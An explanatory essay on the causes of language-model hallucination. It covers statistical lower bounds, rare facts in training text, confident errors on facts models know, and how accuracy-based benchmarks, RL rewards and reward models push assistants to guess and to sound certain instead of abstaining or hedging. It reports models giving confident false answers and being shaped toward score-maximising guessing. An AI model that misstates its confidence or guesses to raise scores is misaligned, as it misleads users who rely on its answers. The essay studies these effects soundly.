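Das and Srivastava show that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. Hallucination is almost certain if a model innovates, meaning that it gives some probability to unseen statements, and no much weaker condition is sufficient. A calibrated model innovates whenever there is any missing mass, but many badly calibrated models innovate too.

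Das and Srivastava also show that if there are 10,000 times as many unseen statements as there could possibly be true ones, then, with 99% probability, at least 99% of the new statements a model generates are false. This result does not depend on the amount of training text, so more text helps only if it makes the model generate new statements less often.

A second argument depends on how a model divides its probability among unseen statements. If the probability is spread widely, most of it goes to false statements, because so few are true. If a large share goes to a single statement, that statement is almost certainly false, because the model has no basis for picking out a true one. Either way, the hallucination rate is very likely to be at least 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate. This lower bound is more certain to hold than the first, but it is tiny when there are many true statements.

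Developers can measure innovation directly, by checking generated statements against the training text, but they can only estimate missing mass and miscalibration indirectly. Das and Srivastava's experiments offer only weak evidence that measuring innovation would be useful for real chatbots. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But their judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether each generated text could pass as a review, so a text that failed was more likely to be garbled than to be a plausible falsehood.

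### When unseen facts are not random

All of these results assume that a model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. Birthdays come close to meeting this assumption, but the training text contains clues to many other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model can learn this habit and correctly predict what they ate on a day the text does not cover.

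Partial clues greatly reduce errors only when they nearly settle the answer. If the text narrowed each missing birthday to ten equally likely dates, a calibrated model that answered would still be wrong nine times out of ten. A missing mass of 20% would then produce an error rate of 18%, compared with almost 20% without clues.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can discover almost nothing under the original assumptions, because practically every new statement is false. They add a set of candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes candidates would make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination. If the chance is 10%, it would make one discovery for every nine hallucinations.

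Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. They checked the proposals against results from after the models' original training. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. A developer who lowers the singleton rate to reduce hallucination may therefore also lose some correct new ideas, at least in fields where the data contains useful patterns.

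### Users may ask about rarer things

Like Theorem 2, Theorem 3 assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training text. In the example of 1,000 mentions, the next mention from the source has about a 10% chance of naming someone new, because celebrities dominate the source. If users instead chose people at random from all 10,000, the singleton rate would still be 10%, but 98% of the questions would be about someone the model has never read about, because 9,800 of them don't appear in the text.

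Users who ask only about the 100 celebrities would never need a missing fact. But questions about rare things may be more common if people turn to a chatbot for what they cannot easily find elsewhere. A singleton rate therefore does not predict how often users will receive false answers.

More text would not necessarily make singletons disappear. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the fraction of distinct items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. The singleton rate can still fall as such a collection grows, because it is the number of singletons divided by the number of all examples, and most of the new examples may repeat familiar facts. Developers raise the rate when they remove duplicate documents, since an obituary that three websites carried may then appear only once.

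### Counting facts in real training text

Measuring a real singleton rate would require identifying every fact in a training text and recognising it in all its wordings. AI companies rarely publish the text they use, so researchers work with openly documented models such as OLMo 2. Even then, the counts are approximate. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a sentence as stating a fact if it names both of the things the fact connects, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer. This method can miss a fact spread over two sentences, and it can count a sentence that mentions both names for some other reason. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separately counts how often a text mentions a person or thing and how often it uses a particular name for them.

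Searching the training text for exact wording can make its gaps look much larger than they are. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that 41% of the key phrases in one set of trivia questions, and 55% in another set of questions, never occurred in the training text. One of the missing phrases was "ubuntu project founder". Ubuntu is a widely used operating system, so the training text probably identifies its founder in other words.

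*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models on multiple-choice questions, some drawn from their training text and others about events after their training. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 70–76% on the first kind and 33–34% on the second. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 80–83% and about 44%, so greater size improved both scores but hardly narrowed the gap. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had removed every question about later events that any of the models could answer without seeing the answer options.

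The same study looked at people and things that appear exactly once in the training text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states reached 84% on these rare facts, compared with 54% for the models' own answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that models often store a rare fact but fail to express it. In the proof of the upper bound, the ideal program recalls every singleton perfectly. Real models' failure to do this is one reason to expect their error rates to exceed the theorem's minimum.

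Commercial models show a similar pattern, although researchers have to use a stand-in for how often each fact appears in the training text. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, used citation counts when they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. In two open training texts they checked, papers with fewer than five citations hardly appeared, and highly cited ones appeared much more often. The error rate, which counted both invented and omitted authors, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones.

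These percentages would probably have been lower if the instructions had let the models abstain instead of telling them to return only a list of names. The pattern also has more than one possible cause. Zhong and colleagues concluded from a multiple-choice test that the models had mostly failed to retrieve the authors' names rather than lacked the information altogether. The models also made mistakes about highly cited papers, whose authors' names appear many times in the training text. The singleton rate for such facts is close to zero, so the theorem cannot explain those errors.

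## False answers about well-documented facts

Language models also make false statements about things that their training text covers well, so rare facts cannot be the whole explanation of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented books and articles, a prominent kind of hallucination, seem to count against their account. A real publication is usually mentioned in many places, because its authors list it on their web pages and CVs and other writers cite it. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, and so should the theorem's minimum error rate. A high actual rate is consistent with a low minimum, but it needs another cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

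They inferred the low singleton rate from how publishing works rather than measuring it. Rarity may still explain many false references to obscure papers like those Zhong and colleagues tested, though not to highly cited ones. Some users also ask for a source that supports a particular claim when none exists, and then any title that seems to fit will be false.

A language model can produce a convincing reference that matches no real publication, because it gives some probability to every sequence of words and the format of a reference is as regular as spelling. A database, by contrast, returns nothing when a search finds no match.

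### Models that cannot represent the pattern

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no version of it can represent the pattern in the data. A straight line cannot separate the points inside a circle from those outside it, however many points one collects. A model can also be poor because training did not find a good version, even though one exists.

Kalai and colleagues give a bound for misspecified models. Take every possible setting of a model's parameters, turn each into a classifier with every possible cut, and call the lowest misclassification rate among them opt. Theorem 2 then implies

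err ≥ 2 × opt − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

In words, if even the best classifier that a type of model can provide often confuses right and wrong answers, every calibrated model of that type will often generate errors. As before, the bound is useless for questions with only one wrong answer. Theorem 4 fixes this for multiple-choice questions that have one right answer and no option to abstain:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

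C is the smallest number of choices that any question offers. The bound no longer has a δ term, so it also holds for badly calibrated models.

The proof uses a cut chosen at random between 0 and 1, so an answer with a model probability of 30% lies above the cut 30% of the time. The classifier therefore rejects the right answer as often as the model fails to generate it. Right answers make up half of the classification task, so these mistakes contribute err/2 to the average misclassification rate. The classifier also accepts each wrong answer as often as the model generates it. The other half of the task is split among at least C − 1 wrong answers, so these mistakes contribute at most err/(2(C − 1)). Adding the two contributions and rearranging shows that err is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the average misclassification rate. The best classifier's misclassification rate is no higher than this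 average, so the theorem follows.

Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, are a simple example. They predict each word from the two words before it. Suppose a trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability, q, in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first sentence and q on the second, which averages to 1/2 whatever q is.

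Theorem 4 gives the same figure. C is 2, and opt is 1/2 because any classifier built from the model has to label "her mind" the same way after both sentences, so it is wrong about one. More training text would not help, even though English has many examples of the pattern. A model that used more of the preceding words could get both sentences right, but the amount of text such models need grows exponentially with the number of words they use.

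### Counting letters

OpenAI's preprint "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a May 2025 test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The word was in the prompt, so the errors can't be explained by a fact missing from the training text.

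The difficulty comes from how the model receives the word. Software splits the text into tokens, in this case perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, and passes the model a code number for each one. The code for EEP does not show which letters are in the token. The model can count the letters only if it has learned from other text how each token is spelled and can combine the spellings.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably. It spelled out the word and checked each letter before answering. The researchers conclude that R1 is a better model for this task than V3, assuming the two had similar training text. They consider the unusual question a less important cause, since the reasoning models could handle it. R1 could also spell the word correctly, so tokens make counting harder but not impossible.

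### Hard computations, unfamiliar questions and false text

Some answers follow from available information but would take too long to compute. In the preprint's example, a user gives a model an encrypted message and asks for the original. The training text might describe the cipher in full and include many messages alongside their encrypted versions, perhaps enough to determine the secret key in principle. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can use this information to tell true decryptions from false ones much better than chance.

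Let β measure how much better than chance a classifier does, so that its misclassification rate is (1 − β)/2. For M possible messages, Theorem 2 gives an error rate of at least

1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ

With 10,000 possible messages, a β of 1% and a δ of zero, the model would give a false decryption at least 98.98% of the time. It could avoid this by answering that it cannot decrypt the message, but δ would then be large. The result depends on the cipher being secure, which nobody has proved for any cipher with a short, reusable key.

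Models also make errors on questions unlike those in their training text. The preprint's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which it describes as unlikely to appear in training text. This is an odd choice, because the riddle is well known. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has a better example. A user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Hu and colleagues suggest that training text connects short distances with walking so often that this association outweighs the purpose of the trip.

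Models also copy falsehoods from their training text. The theorems exclude this cause by assuming error-free text, and the preprint doesn't treat it formally because the researchers think the mechanism is obvious. If 30% of the sentences about a popular myth state it as fact, a model that matched the text perfectly would do the same 30% of the time. More text from the same source would not help. Repetition, which protects against errors about rare facts, does harm when the repeated statement is false.

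The preprint cites studies of models repeating such errors, including one on conspiracy theories and one on deliberately poisoned medical data. It adds that post-training reduces some of these errors, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But false text does not explain miscounted letters, and it probably doesn't explain an error when the same model answers the same question correctly in a different context.

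### Wrong answers from models that can give the right one

Several experiments have looked for errors of this last kind. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested three small base models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on two large sets of trivia questions. They asked each question six times in a neutral format, once taking the model's most likely words and five times with some randomness. If all six answers were right, they counted the model as knowing the fact. They then asked the question again with added text in front of it.

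| Text added before the question | Wrong answers to questions the model "knew" |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–12% |
| An invented person asking for help with very hard questions | 4–13% |
| A story about a weak student, Bob, who only needs to pass a test | 4–14% |
| Three other questions with false answers | 11–24% |

With the instruction to be factual, Mistral's answer for the location of the Java Trench changed from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific, and Llama's answer for Greenland's national animal changed from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The last two rows are weaker evidence of a problem, because a base model predicts how a text will continue, and a text that describes a weak student or already contains three false answers may well continue with another mistake. This does not explain the errors that followed the instruction to be factual.

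The test for knowledge is also imperfect. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly would pass six independent trials about half the time, so the models probably knew some of the "known" facts less reliably than the label suggests. Telling the models to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors about known facts, but at most 3.2% of errors on questions that the models had failed in all six trials. This difference is evidence that the label is still informative.

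In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) later measured how confident models are when they make these errors. They used the story about Bob and a new prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most likely one, and how much the answer's meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors about known facts were still above it.

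Some confident errors are normal, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten answers it gives with 90% confidence. But for every model and measure, the same questions produced confident errors with both prompts more often than chance would predict. The researchers took all the questions that produced a confident error with either prompt and calculated what share did so with both. For Llama on one set of questions, using the first measure, this share was 27%, compared with about 4% for random selections of the same number of errors.

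Neither post-training nor greater size removed the problem. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma's certainty in its errors was as high with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion, and sometimes slightly higher. These models are small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's leading chatbots.

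### Choosing between two scientists

Hu and colleagues tested larger commercial models. They used Wikipedia to find pairs of scientists with very similar careers and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. Each model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. They also asked it two separate questions to check whether it could recall the deciding facts about each scientist. In a control condition, they supplied both scientists' profiles along with the description.

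The table gives results for 2,925 pairs. The last column is the share of errors in the names-only condition where the model answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Errors despite both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
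| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

The model had answered both separate questions wrongly in at most 5.5% of the errors. A model can get a single question right by luck, so the last column may overstate how often it had the facts. Still, ignorance alone is a poor explanation for most of these errors. The models could also compare the candidates almost perfectly when given their profiles, but they often failed to recall the relevant fact while choosing between two names. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek greatly, as it had with counting letters, but it barely helped GPT-5.2. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

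A second test required no recall, because each of its 500 questions about everyday choices, like the one about the car wash, contained the deciding detail. In one, a payroll office scans receipts while a toll agency needs the original for a refund, and the user asks which version to give to payroll. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. This test is less directly about hallucination than the one about scientists, since a bad recommendation is not quite a false statement of fact.

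Hu and colleagues think that frequent associations in the training text override the right answer. For example, text about special relativity is nearly always about Einstein. If a description says that a physicist did *not* formulate the theory, a model choosing between Fermi and Einstein may still pick Einstein. Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model prefers the answer with the more frequent association. One assumption is that the rest of the question does not change the model's preference between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result.

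Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time in the others. A simple preference for famous names would have had the opposite effect. The researchers now suspect narrower associations, such as those between a scientist and a particular award or institution. They could not count these because they had no access to the models' training text, and they describe their evidence as behavioural, not as a finding about what happens inside the models.

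### Explaining an error or only classifying it

The statistical account shows exactly why a trigram model must be wrong half the time, and why a calibrated model gives false decryptions if the cipher is secure. It explains letter-counting errors and invented references much less fully. Kalai and colleagues attribute both to poor models, but nobody has calculated opt for a modern network on either task. If a model of the same type can count letters by spelling words out, opt may be close to zero once such reasoning is allowed, and the bound would not imply that the model must make errors. The fault would then lie in training that failed to find a good version of the model, which neither of the bounds on opt covers.

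The account is weakest on errors about facts that a model can otherwise state correctly. Suppose a question has one right answer and 1,000 plausible wrong ones, with no option to abstain. A model gives 90% of its probability to one wrong answer and 10% to the right one. Both are above the cut of 1/1,000, so the classifier accepts both and rightly rejects the other 999. Its misclassification rate is only 0.05%. All of the model's output and all of the true text lie above the cut, so δ is zero. Theorem 2 then gives

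err ≥ 0.1% − 0.1% − 0 = 0

The model is wrong 90% of the time, and nothing in the theorem predicts the error or accounts for it.

Sorting errors by the model's knowledge and certainty can show which remedies are likely to work, but it does not explain the errors either. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) divided hallucinations into four kinds, according to whether the model had the right answer and whether it was certain of the wrong one. They then altered the models' internal activity, aiming to bring out stored knowledge. This reduced errors about known facts by up to 22%, but errors about unknown facts by less than 8%. The difference suggests that the two groups have different causes, but it does not show why a model fails to give an answer it has stored. Explaining that requires evidence about the internal circuits that determine whether and how a model answers.

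These errors are also a reason not to reject entirely the belief that hallucination is a glitch. A base model's guesses about birthdays it hasn't seen are a by-product of successful pretraining. But a model that moved the Java Trench to the Pacific after being told to be factual would be a worse predictor of accurate text. "Glitch" is a reasonable word for that kind of error, even if it is common.

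## How scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

A base model guesses because it imitates text, but post-training gives developers a chance to teach an assistant when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives this stage partly because developers compare models by accuracy. Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, just like a false answer, so a model that guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits it does not know. The argument combines a short proof about scores with a claim about how AI companies develop their models, and the evidence for that claim is much less complete.

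### Why a guess beats an abstention

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response either 1 or 0, with at least one response scoring 1 and every abstention scoring 0. Observation 1 of the Nature paper states that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever probability a model assigns to each answer being correct.

An abstention always scores 0. Some other response must be correct, so the responses' probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1. Since the number of possible responses is finite, at least one must have a probability above zero, and giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true however unsure the model is. With 365 possible dates for a birthday, the best guess may have only a 1/365 chance of being right, but it is still a better choice than abstaining.

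Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 birthdays it does not know. If it guesses at random, it will get about 3 right on average, for an accuracy of 0.3%, while a model that always abstains will have an accuracy of zero. The guessing model has a 94% chance of getting at least one birthday right and so ranking above the abstaining model, and it can never rank below it. Its users would receive hundreds of false birthdays for every true one, but accuracy counts only the correct answers.

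Binary grading also favours precise answers over vague ones. OpenAI's preprint compares language models to students who bluff in exams by writing "September 30" when they know only that it was "Sometime in autumn". The exact date might earn them the mark, but the vague answer would earn nothing.

Kalai and colleagues measured the effect on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, without telling the models how it would be scored.

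| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

These figures differ slightly from those in OpenAI's post, which came from another run, but o4-mini has the higher accuracy in both. On the test's 4,326 questions, it gave about 200 more correct answers than GPT-5-mini and about 2,400 more wrong ones. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher.

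The two models may also differ in factual knowledge, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of guessing. Running GPT-5-mini again with the instruction that only correct answers would earn credit gives a cleaner comparison. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%, so each additional correct answer came with nearly ten additional wrong ones.

### Ten influential benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing benchmarks, and three benchmarks appear on both. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own benchmark.

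| Benchmark | What models have to do | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | HELM and Open LLM |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | HELM and Open LLM |
| IFEval | Follow detailed writing instructions | HELM and Open LLM |
| Omni-MATH | Solve difficult mathematics problems | HELM |
| WildBench | Respond to real users' chats | HELM |
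| BIG-Bench Hard | Complete 23 varied tasks | Open LLM |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve competition mathematics problems | Open LLM |
| MuSR | Reason through problems in several steps | Open LLM |
| SWE-bench | Fix 2,294 real software problems | Its own |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,500 expert-level questions | Its own |

Only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. A language model grades each response on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer that contains a hallucination.

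AI companies pay attention to these benchmarks. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same tests. Tests designed to measure hallucination receive less attention. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field quoted in OpenAI's preprint, these tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

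The review covers leaderboards that summarise general ability, but other tests reward abstention. HELM also includes a social bias benchmark in which one question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Several of the ten benchmarks test coding, mathematics or following instructions instead of recall. Their scoring would encourage models to invent birthdays only if a habit of guessing carries over between kinds of task, which the review did not examine.

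The researchers reviewed these leaderboards in June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. The review is therefore weak evidence about how the leading leaderboards of late 2026 treat abstention. In two later examples cited in the Nature paper, Google used accuracy as its headline figure for SimpleQA when it announced Gemini 3 in 2025, but Anthropic used a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

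### Why one good hallucination test is not enough

A well-designed test can measure how often a model hallucinates on the questions it contains. OpenAI objects that such a test will have little effect on models while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. This objection concerns incentives, so it does not refute the belief that one good test could *measure* hallucination. The same model's hallucination rate varies widely between tests, which is better evidence against that belief.

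A single test that penalizes wrong answers does little to discourage guessing when the other tests score by accuracy. Suppose developers rank models by their average score on ten tests, and a model is unsure about 20% of the questions in each. If it guesses on those questions instead of abstaining, it is right a quarter of the time. Guessing adds 5 percentage points to its score on each of the nine tests that use accuracy. On the tenth, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, guessing lowers its score by 10 points. The model's average still rises by 3.5 points.

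This example assumes that the model behaves the same way everywhere. *Paper close reading*, a commentary posted on the online forum LessWrong about the preprint's abstract and introduction, raises the possibility that developers could train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy scoring would then do little harm to ordinary users. But a model cannot reliably infer from a question alone whether a wrong answer will be penalized, so Kalai and colleagues want tests to state their scoring.

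Adding a measure of confidence to an existing test does not solve the problem either. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. One that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error without ever hallucinating.

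### Do benchmark scores cause hallucination?

Observation 1 describes the behaviour that would maximise a model's score, but it does not show that any real model was trained to maximise it. Developers normally keep benchmark questions out of training, and OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In a talk about the preprint, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical".

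Kalai and colleagues reply that scores influence models through developers' choices. A team that tries several datasets, designs or training methods will tend to keep whichever scores best. To show how this could block improvements, they tested a technique in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the technique cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on SimpleQA from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy also fell for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A team that kept only changes that raised accuracy would reject it.

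The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that any company has acted on it. In the researchers' own example, OpenAI accepted lower accuracy when it released GPT-5-mini, which scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, and then advertised the new model's lower error rate.

Models also differ in how readily they abstain, which would be surprising if shared benchmarks were the main influence on them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), baseline abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across four models. The researchers did not determine whether training objectives, human feedback or something else explained the variation.

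### When accuracy is the training reward

Accuracy has a more direct effect when developers use it as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the program is a binary grader, and Observation 1 applies to the training itself.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how this training affects abstention. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. All the problems had answers, so abstaining never earned a reward.

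The researchers then gave the models questions that cannot be answered. On a set of 600 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and only 8% afterwards. Abstention also fell sharply in the other models. One problem asked which number someone had erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. The researchers had removed the detail that the numbers started at 1, so the problem had no unique solution. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

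Shi and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, which earned the reward only if the model abstained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the 600 problems. It also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% after standard training. Its accuracy on five tests of answerable mathematics problems fell by 0 to 7 percentage points. The smallest model hardly improved on the 600 problems and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training.

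This is good evidence that the reward affects whether a model abstains, at least in small models. The 99% figure may be partly due to indiscriminate refusal, because the researchers did not test the models on factual questions that do have answers. The effect of such a small change is consistent with OpenAI's claim that a few tests cannot outweigh many others, because an unanswerable problem contains a clue, such as a missing number, that a model can find by reasoning. When the model was merely unsure about an answerable problem, guessing still had a better expected reward than abstaining. Developers can change this by penalising wrong answers in training, although, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), teaching models to abstain in this way has proved difficult.

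### What post-training does to confidence

A model could keep guessing after post-training because its confidence is no longer a good indicator of when it is likely to be wrong. The best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues cite to show that pretrained models are well calibrated. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was clearly worse afterwards.

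This was a loss of confidence calibration, which doesn't imply more guessing, because a poorly calibrated model can still abstain often. Successful post-training should even worsen distribution calibration, because a model that replaces false answers with abstentions no longer matches its training text.

Newer evidence on confidence is mixed. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained one small assistant on mathematics problems using several methods, including reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities favoured a few possible next words. When they compared a problem the original assistant went on to solve with one it failed, its confidence before reasoning was higher for the solved problem 59% of the time. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 32%, below the 50% expected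 by chance.

Once the model had finished reasoning, however, its confidence became useful. The researchers had each model attempt every problem many times and took its most common answer. Counting only the most confident tenth of attempts raised the accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points for models trained to imitate a stronger model by two different methods. Reinforcement learning therefore changed when the model's confidence was informative, rather than simply making it uninformative. The study covered only mathematics, so its findings may not apply to factual recall.

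### Why wrong answers sound certain

Accuracy scoring can explain why a model answers instead of abstaining, but not why its wrong answers sound so sure. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912" the same mark as "It was 1912". Human feedback is a more likely source of the confident tone. Developers often use people's choices between responses to train a reward model, which then scores the assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people mark down responses that admit uncertainty, so assistants learn to produce whatever looks like knowledge.

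Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found some support for this in four datasets used to train a reward model. Hedged wording, such as "I think it's", appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic wording, such as "I'm sure", was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so there was a preference against hedging but none for emphasis. The differences are small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

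The reward model's preference was much clearer. It scored the opening words of answers about capital cities, giving plain statements an average of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Zhou and colleagues also found that several older models used more hedged than emphatic wording before training on human feedback, and more emphatic than hedged wording afterward.

A false answer can mislead people even when it is stated without emphasis. In an experiment, 25 participants relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

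More recent reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of a leading ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. An ideal reward model would score a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one, but all five scored the direct version higher. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias towards responses that state a high confidence score.

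These studies mostly concern hedged answers, not abstentions. A reward model that gives lower scores to "I think" may well score "I don't know" even lower, but that would need a separate test. The studies best explain why false answers so often lack any warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. That difference was too small to make hedging a reliable sign of error. When a question left out who or what it was about, only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.

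Human feedback can also reward false answers because raters do not know the truth. *Paper close reading* suggests this as another cause of hallucination, one that could weaken remedies based on scoring. Suppose a rater accepts half of all plausible wrong birthdays as correct. A random guess then gets credit about 50% of the time, although it is right only once in 365. Even if the rater gave 40% credit for abstaining, guessing would score higher on average. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in benchmarks, where language models acting as judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct.

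### Objections to the incentive account

In a reply to OpenAI's post, Russ Abbott rejects the idea that incentives explain hallucination. He argues that developers train language models to produce fluent text, so we have no reason to expect the models to distinguish true statements from false ones. He thinks that penalising a model's errors misunderstands what it is for, much like expecting a 3D printer to judge whether the detailed objects it makes will work.

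Abbott's description fits pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues also start from the fact that the training text has no labels for truth. The description doesn't fit post-training, where rewards can depend on whether an answer is correct. Shi and colleagues' models learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions when abstaining earned a reward, and GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA without being told to. Both results suggest that language models can learn more than fluency.

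*Paper close reading* raises a harder problem for the account. If developers train models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing, why do the leading models hallucinate less as their benchmark scores rise? The best reply is that accuracy scoring is only one influence on hallucination. Models make fewer errors as they learn more facts, and developers also work on hallucination directly. Accuracy scoring could still keep the error rate higher than it would otherwise be by rewarding guesses about what the models do not know.

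This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because the account is consistent with both falling and rising error rates. A fair test would be to develop two assistants from the same base model, using accuracy to make every choice for one and a score that penalises errors for the other. Kalai and colleagues instead changed the instructions and scoring for models that companies had already finished. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to treat benchmark scoring as a contributing cause of unknown size. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) similarly list it as one of four sources of hallucination, alongside flawed data, theoretical limits and the trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

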